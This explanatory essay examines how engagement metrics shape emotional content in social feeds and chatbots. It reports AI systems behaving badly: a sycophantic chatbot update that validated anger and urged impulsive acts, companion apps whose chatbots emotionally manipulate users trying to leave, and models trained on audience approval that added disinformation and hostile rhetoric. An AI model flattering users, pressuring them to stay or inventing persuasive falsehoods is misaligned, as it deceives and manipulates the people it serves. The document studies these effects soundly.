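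Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But users in a small trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The company's tests included ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, none of which was designed to detect sycophancy.

OpenAI says that the update praised people but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. An agreeable chatbot will tell furious people that their anger is justified, so a system trained on approval can still spread bad feeling.

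### How people respond to a flattering chatbot

The most thorough measurements come from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed what users had done, or planned to do, 49 per cent more often. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had voted against the poster every time, but the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

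On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time, and the models did so "48%" more. This seems to mean percentage points, which would put the models at about 87 per cent. But the rate excludes answers that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved, which left only 885 of 3,027 answers for the typical model. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the rates may not hold for current chatbots.

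The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. After eight exchanges, those with the approving chatbot rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than those with the disapproving one, and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were 13 per cent more inclined to return to it with similar questions. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after disapproving advice, compared with 50 per cent after approving advice.

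This study tests the fifth premise more directly than most, because it compares pleasant and unpleasant answers about the same event, and people preferred the pleasant ones. It had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. Approval may therefore have attracted people, or criticism may have put them off. The study also recorded only what participants said they intended to do, not whether they came back.

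Criticism of the user also isn't a good proxy for the negative material in feeds, much of which is about other people. Users might have liked a chatbot even more if it had called the other person in the quarrel a monster.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

AI companion apps offer friendship or romance with a chatbot. Most earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they lose revenue when a user leaves. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what six popular apps do when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations with each app, saying goodbye after four exchanges. Five of the apps responded to the goodbye with emotional manipulation in 37.4 per cent of cases on average, from 13.5 per cent at Chai to 59 per cent at PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never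 did.

The researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built for the study and then say goodbye. Each person got a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones taken from the audit, and could stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with one of these replies and rated from 0 to 100 how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

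| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Wish to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say ("fear of missing out") | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
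| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one. Anger helped explain the extra messages in all five groups, but not the extra time, which suggests that annoyed people sent a quick protest and left. Curiosity explained why the promise of one more thing worked so well. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the increase. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In three-quarters of them, people repeated that they wanted to go, and in 43 per cent, people answered politely, as if to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings.

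The most effective line was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." De Freitas and colleagues call this tactic "fear of missing out", but they define it as holding out a possible benefit, and the feeling they measured was curiosity, so it is closer to a small reward than to a threat. The line was also the only manipulative reply that kept people for over a minute and a half without increasing their desire to abandon the app. The chatbot's needy plea kept people for the shortest time and was nearly as off-putting as the reply in which it grabbed the user's arm.

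Guilt might work better on someone who has confided in the same companion for a year. The participants had known their companions for 15 minutes. In a second experiment, five minutes of chat gave the same result as 15, but that experiment used only the curiosity line.

If the companies had tuned their chatbots' goodbyes for engagement, the curiosity line should have been the most common in the audit. It made up only 16 per cent of the manipulative replies, while complaints about leaving too soon made up 34 per cent and neediness 21 per cent. The audit can't show where the replies came from, but a chatbot told to play a devoted partner might produce clingy goodbyes without anyone having tested whether they work.

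### Streaks

Some apps count how many days in a row a person has used them and reset the count after a missed day. This adds a threat to a pleasant habit. Suppose a learner gets 3 units of pleasure from a language lesson, but on a tired evening it takes 4 units of effort. She would normally skip it. But if losing her 200-day streak would hurt by 2 units, she does the lesson, because it leaves her only 1 unit worse off, while skipping it would leave her 2 units worse off.

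On most evenings the lesson is enough to motivate the learner, and the threat of loss matters only when it isn't. The threat also takes very little effort from the company, since the learner built up what she is afraid to lose. Loss aversion would strengthen the effect, though the example doesn't depend on it.

A rising streak count can also make users proud, so frequent visits don't prove that they fear losing it. An experiment could separate the two motives by randomly giving some users a count that resets when they miss a day and others a running total that never falls, since both groups could feel proud but only the first could lose their progress. The comparison would have to include people who miss a day, because they no longer have a streak to protect. A learner whose count drops from 200 to 0 may give up, when they would have carried on if it had stayed at 200.

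### Language models competing for an audience

The flattering chatbots had to please one user at a time. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over a group. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 readers simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version most readers preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

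They then had the trained models compete against the originals, so a win rate of 50 per cent would mean no improvement. Under the second method, Qwen's social media posts won 57.5 per cent of the time. The share of its posts that contained disinformation, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. El and Zou report this as an increase of 188.6 per cent, which amounts to about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's posts won 52.4 per cent of the time, and the share containing disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent.

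In the campaign statements, populist rhetoric rose from 26.7 to 29.9 per cent with Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 per cent with Llama. The paper's abstract pairs Llama's 4.9 per cent gain in votes with Qwen's increases of 22.3 per cent in disinformation and 12.5 per cent in populism. Llama's own increases were 26.2 per cent in disinformation and 8.5 per cent in populism.

The researchers tested only the sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent). The voters were simulated, and real voters may react differently.

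The study didn't score the messages for valence, but training on the same kind of choice produced both hostile and pleasant additions in its examples. A campaign statement that had praised the candidate as a defender of the Constitution now included an enemy, the "radical progressive left". A pitch for a watch case now included a false claim about a soft silicone material, which the product description never mentioned.

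### Whether the measure decides the valence

These cases suggest the hypothesis that the feelings a system exploits depend on the behaviour it measures. Ratings would favour content that pleases, because people use them to say whether they liked something. Replies would favour content that provokes, since people often have more to say when they object to something. Obstacles to leaving would favour appeals to guilt and loss, because a user who is trying to leave has already decided that staying isn't pleasant enough.

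Some of the evidence fits the hypothesis well. The same American news outlets got more likes for positive tweets and more replies for negative ones. The GPT-4o update gave users' ratings more weight, and the chatbot became more flattering. If the hypothesis is right, the fifth premise holds for a feed that gives heavy weight to replies but not for a chatbot trained on approval.

Other results don't fit the pattern of ratings favoring positive content and replies favoring negative content. On Facebook, negative news posts drew fewer comments than other posts, although a comment is a kind of reply. Outrage on Twitter earns likes, which are ratings. When companion apps made it harder to leave, appeals to curiosity worked much better than appeals to guilt. In El and Zou's experiment, the audience's preference was much like a rating, but it made campaign statements more hostile.

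The hypothesis explains more of the evidence if raters favour whatever sides with them, whether or not it is pleasant. An attack on a rival party sides with the reader, and telling an angry man that his family is to blame sides with him. That would explain why outrage gets likes and why the GPT-4o update encouraged anger. It might also explain the campaign statements, if enough of the simulated readers shared the candidate's dislikes. It doesn't explain the Facebook comments or the companion apps.

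A platform could test this version by randomly assigning users to feeds that rank the same posts by either predicted likes or predicted replies. If it is right, attacks on the reader's opponents should do well in both feeds, while attacks on the reader's own side should do well only in the feed ranked by replies.

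## What happens when the ranking goal is changed

If the weights in a ranking formula fill a feed with hostile posts, changing them should change the feed. Facebook and X have both tried this across their whole platforms, and researchers have re-sorted thousands of people's feeds without the companies' help. The companies' changes also reached the people who write posts, which an experiment on only some readers' feeds can't do. What outsiders know about those changes comes mostly from leaked documents and one former executive.

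### Facebook's points for reactions and comments

From 2017, Facebook's ranking counted each "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry" reaction as five likes. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post report on internal documents, explains that the company wanted to reverse a decline in posting. It took a reaction as a sign that a post had made a stronger impression than a like would suggest. Mark Zuckerberg once encouraged people to click "angry" at things they disliked, although the click led Facebook to show similar posts more often.

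In 2018 Facebook rebuilt its feed around what it called "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, lists the points the company used to measure success. A like earned 1 point, a reaction 5 and a significant comment 30, with multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

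Zuckerberg had told the public to expect people to spend less time on Facebook, and they did. But the decline in comments slowed, and in tests that August the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. In surveys by the company's data scientists that summer, however, many users said their feeds had got worse. A team that judged the change by daily use would have had little reason to reverse it, which counts against the hope that needing users to return stops a platform from making their feeds worse.

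The change is also the best evidence that ranking encourages people to write negative posts, because it altered the rewards for everyone at once. According to an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50 to 80 per cent. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement.

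These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that has turned nasty has a reason to blame the software. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts, but his site's traffic had just fallen 13 per cent. A security firm found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose 43 per cent in 15 months, but its count began with the 2017 clashes over Catalan independence, which would have raised tempers under any ranking.

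### Taking the points away

Facebook first tried keeping the rewards and adding penalties for harmful posts, but this failed for posts with very high scores. Although an average post scored a few hundred, some scored as much as a billion. A penalty that halved a score of a billion still left 500 million, so the post stayed at the top of the feed.

Facebook cut the weight of each reaction to four likes in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it set the weight of "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes. According to Merrill and Oremus, the company's data scientists then found that users got less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same.

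Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the Post's headline singles out anger when all five new reactions had the same bonus. The totals support this objection. Each week in 2020, people clicked "angry" 429 million times, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At the original weight of five, "love" would have supplied 55 billion points a week and "angry" about 2 billion.

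But angry clicks were much more common on toxic posts, misinformation and low-quality political news, so the bonus could move those posts far up the feed while hardly affecting the rest. Angry clicks supplied less than 2 per cent of the points from these three buttons, which may also be why removing the bonus had so little downside.

The result fits the claim that weights cause amplification, but it's an imperfect test. Facebook changed several weights at once and stopped counting one-character comments, which people had used to game the ranking. The Post doesn't report how large the reductions were. And the data scientists measured misinformation and violence, which only partly overlap with anger.

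### X's boost for friends' posts

X's change was a different kind of test because the company tried to reduce anger by raising a weight. 404 Media reported that Nikita Bier, the former head of product who blamed ragebait mainly on predicted replies, wrote on 18 August 2026 that X had given the reply predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post" the month before. He said ragebait fell by an order of magnitude, or roughly 90 per cent.

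Raising the weight on replies to friends can reduce ragebait because posts compete for a limited number of places. Suppose a stranger's infuriating post has a 3 per cent chance of a like and the same chance of a reply. Under X's August weights (0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, and a multiplier of 0.75 for strangers), it scores about 0.12. A friend's pleasant post with a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.10 and ranks lower. If a reply to a friend counts for 20, the friend's post scores 0.25 and ranks higher. But the boost also raises the scores of posts that start quarrels between friends.

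Bier's figures are a company insider's claim, and they don't quite match the code that X published that month. In the code, the boost raises a reply from 5 points to 20. That is four times the original score, or 15 points more, so he may have meant an addition rather than a multiplication. He also didn't say how X identified ragebait or over what period it fell.

Independent evidence is very limited. In Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026), the reporter writes that their own feed "suggests otherwise", but this is one person's impression. The study that prompted Bier's reply can't test his claim because its data come from 2024. An outside audit that compared the same users before and after July 2026, using a fixed definition of ragebait, could test it.

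### Moving hostile posts up and down

Researchers who can't change a platform's ranking weights can still reorder the posts on a user's screen. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) is the preprint of an experiment mentioned earlier that did this. It moved posts expressing partisan animosity and anti-democratic attitudes in the feeds of 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024.

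A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four counted as hostile and made up about 11 per cent of what participants saw. After three days without any change, a browser extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of one group and added more of them to the feeds of another for a week. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

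Compared with those controls, the first group saw 91 per cent fewer hostile posts and ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100. The second group saw 23 per cent more and ended 2.5 degrees colder. If attitudes responded in proportion to the number of hostile posts, the first group should have moved about four times as far as the second. The margins of error are wide enough to allow for that ratio (0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the first group and 0.2 to 4.8 for the second), so the experiment is much better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

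Participants also answered short questions inside the feed. When they saw fewer hostile posts, their anger fell by 5 points on a 100-point scale and their sadness by about 4. When they saw more, both rose by similar amounts. Neither change affected how calm or excited they felt, so at least in this study, a feed could be made less upsetting without becoming duller. The emotional effects were no longer detectable by the end of the week.

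Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement, but that doesn't rule out a loss. People shown fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46 per cent of what they saw, against 0.74 per cent in their control group, and liked 4.2 per cent, against 5.0. Both rates rose among people shown more hostile posts. Differences of this size, if real, would matter a great deal to a platform.

In an exploratory comparison, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. A platform might therefore lose little engagement by replacing a hostile political post with a moderate one on the same subject, provided it had enough moderate posts to show.

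### Five rankings on three platforms

A week is too short to show whether people adapt to a new feed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X, which ran from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users to the ordinary ranking or to one of five alternatives, three of them chosen through a competition. Their measure of polarisation combined people's feelings towards each party with how comfortable they were having friends in it.

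| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Lower, not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | Lower, not significant |
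| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both sides to value | Lower, not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news matched to the user's interests from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum | −0.044 SD |

The second ranking used a score with no term for engagement:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

"Persuasion" here seems to cover rhetoric such as moral outrage and scapegoating. A post that scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.2 for persuasion and 0.2 for toxicity gets an overall score of 0.4, while one that scores 0.6 on all three gets 0. On average, the score moved a post by about 30 per cent of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50. But the platform had already chosen which posts went into the list, so what people could see still depended mostly on engagement.

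Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. A randomly chosen participant with an altered feed would be less polarised than one from the control group about 51 per cent of the time. Stray and colleagues also express the result as a fall of 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties, and compare it with the 2.1 degrees in Piccardi's experiment. But Piccardi's figure measures only the change in warmth towards opponents, whereas part of the 1.5 degrees came from participants cooling towards their own side.

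Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, finds it striking that all five alternatives reduced polarisation, and infers that the platforms' own rankings are polarising by default. The agreement among the five is less striking than it looks, because Stray's team compared them all with the same control group. If the control users happened to be slightly more polarised, every alternative would appear to reduce polarisation. The team also tested ten main outcomes. If the alternatives had changed none of them, and the outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 40 per cent chance of at least one passing the usual 5 per cent threshold. The result is more credible because Piccardi's experiment, which used a different method, found an effect in the same direction.

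The effect on engagement was small and differed by platform. People spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* says the team doesn't know why. Stafford speculates that X had made its feed so infuriating that the alternatives were a relief. Another possible reason is that X's ranking had been promoting conservative posts, while 62 per cent of the participants were Democrats or leaned that way.

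Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings accounted for most of this decline, while the ranking that demoted toxic posts caused no significant decline. So a feed that makes people less hostile may also be less pleasant, especially if it adds news they didn't ask for.

Stray and colleagues have left their measurements of the feeds' toxicity for a later paper. The results so far show that different rankings can slightly change attitudes, but they don't show how much hostile content each ranking displaced.

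### Ranking by what people say they want

A platform could also ask some users whether a post was worth their time, train a model to predict other users' answers, and add the prediction to the score. In the earlier invented example, with a weight of 1 on likes and 10 on replies, an infuriating post scored 0.33 and a pleasant one 0.15. Suppose 60 per cent of users would say the pleasant post was worth their time, and 30 per cent would say the same of the infuriating one. The two posts tie when the weight on this prediction, *s*, satisfies 0.15 + 0.6*s* = 0.33 + 0.3*s*, so *s* = 0.6. At any higher weight, the pleasant post ranks above the infuriating one, even though the infuriating one still gets more replies.

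Facebook's head of app integrity told CBS News that the company already uses direct user surveys to inform changes to the News Feed ranking. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Hagey and Horwitz trace this move to survey results. In the Twitter audit, the simulated feed based on stated preferences contained less angry content, but it also showed people fewer posts from the other political side.

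But people answer few surveys. The Challenge put one question a week in participants' feeds and found no significant effects, possibly because so few responded. Only 3,739 participants completed the final survey. A model trained on such answers would mostly learn the tastes of people willing to answer surveys and would have to infer everyone else's.

It is unclear whether people stay longer with a feed ranked this way. Satisfaction and use can move in opposite directions, as they did at Facebook in 2018, when surveyed users complained but daily use mostly improved. In the Challenge, time spent on X rose, although participants across the three platforms reported a slightly worse experience. After the election, users of Bluesky's calmer third feed enjoyed the platform more, but that experiment required them to keep logging in. None of these results comes from a platform that ranked mainly by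 survey answers and then measured how many users remained a year later.

### Warnings that people need

The most obvious danger in demoting negative posts is that some of them are true and urgent. A resident's angry post about brown tap water should reach the neighbours quickly, but a ranking that favours pleasant posts would place it too low for many of them to see.

A platform can demote hostility and leave bad news alone. Piccardi's classifier detected contempt and anti-democratic attitudes, so a flood warning would have kept its place in the feed. Add News put more news into people's feeds, some of it presumably bad, and reduced polarisation about as much as demoting outrage did.

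This reply works less well when the filter is broad. The Challenging Stereotypes ranking did not insert posts that a language model rated as too pessimistic, but a forecast of a bad epidemic can be pessimistic and correct. Add News drew only on established outlets, so it wouldn't have helped the resident with brown water until a reporter had covered the story. A platform that reduces the reward for resharing will slow the spread of some genuine warnings along with the false ones.

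### Dissent, dialect and classifier errors

Anger can also be justified. During Facebook's debate over the "angry" button, one employee pointed out that posts that make people angry might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes. Software that demotes such posts could help those regimes.

Removing a reward for anger has a different effect from penalizing it. When the "angry" reaction has zero weight, a post about a stolen election can still rise through comments and shares, and angry reactions neither help nor hurt it. Facebook's other measure, a 2019 mechanism that demoted posts with unusually many angry reactions, would count those reactions against it. Piccardi's team chose to move posts down and never delete them, and co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern University that they were wary of "censorship concerns". However, moving a post so far down that nobody scrolls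 to it has the same practical effect as deleting it.

Classifier errors add to the problem. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 posts are hostile, and a classifier catches 90 of them but also flags 5 per cent of the other 900. Of the 135 posts demoted, 45, or a third, are harmless. If the classifier misreads a dialect and flags 10 per cent of the harmless posts written in it, half the demoted posts in that dialect will be harmless, even if its speakers are no more hostile than anyone else.

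Stray and colleagues ran into errors of this kind. They dropped the classifiers for profanity, sexually explicit language and flirtation because these flagged too many constructive posts. A classifier meant to detect nuance mostly detected long comments. Budak (2026), in a lecture about the project titled *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, lists the reliance on toxicity scores as one of the project's difficulties. Toxicity scores misjudge speech such as swearing among friends, and people differ in how much they swear.

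Engineers can reduce such errors by testing a classifier separately on each dialect and demoting only clear cases. Piccardi's rule, which required four of eight features, was fairly strict, and the model agreed with trained human raters about as well as they agreed with one another. But if raters share a prejudice, measuring agreement won't reveal it. Adding news or withdrawing a bonus doesn't require judging the tone of each post, so those remedies are safer where nobody has tested the classifier on the people whose posts it will rank.

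### Who chooses the goal

Reducing polarisation is a political aim. A voter who thinks the other party threatens democracy may consider her dislike of it reasonable, and an activist may object to software that makes people less enthusiastic about their own side. Piccardi's list of anti-democratic attitudes includes opposition to bipartisanship, which many people committed to democracy share on some issues.

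But keeping the existing ranking also means choosing what to promote. Facebook decided that a reaction was worth five likes, and that live video, which the company wanted to promote, could count for as much as 600 likes. Even a reverse-chronological feed is biased towards whoever posts most often. The objection is therefore a good reason to publish the goal and let people contest it, but a weaker reason to keep ranking by engagement.

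Letting users choose their own ranking would take the decision away from the company. Several members of the Challenge team are building GreenEarth, open-source software that would let people on Bluesky and related apps pick or design a ranking. But three-quarters of the participants in the 2023 experiment on X were using its default ranked feed, so the default would still shape most feeds. Ziv Epstein, who led the study of X users' values, told 404 Media that feeds built around personal values could become echo chambers, which he called "a very scary and dark reality".

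### Whether one platform can afford it

A company that calms its feed while its rivals don't may lose users to them. Zuckerberg took this sort of risk seriously. Facebook had reduced the boost for civic and health posts likely to be reshared in long chains, after early tests showed that this limited false content. When staff proposed in 2020 to extend the change, he said he wouldn't launch it if it materially reduced "meaningful social interactions", according to an internal memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz.

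The measured effects on platform use vary. Hiding toxic posts for six weeks reduced the time people spent on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Removing the points for anger left activity on Facebook unchanged. The Challenge's rankings reduced daily time on Facebook by 22 seconds and increased it on X by 19 seconds. So a platform can't assume that its current ranking already gets as much attention as possible, or that switching to a calmer one won't lose any.

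None of these experiments reproduces competition between platforms. The Challenge changed feeds only on desktop computers, so participants who missed the usual arguments could still find them in the same app on their phones. Some of the lost minutes may have moved to the phone, which could make the drop in use look larger than it would be if the company changed the feed on every device. The experiment could also have missed people who would have left for a rival if the calmer feed had been the only one available.

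Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation more than their experiment did, partly because writers would adapt to it. That is plausible, since the Polish party says it changed its tone to suit Facebook's new weights in 2018. If writers responded as readily to weights that favoured constructive posts, the platform would have better posts to choose from, and it might lose less from a calmer feed than platforms did in the experiments.
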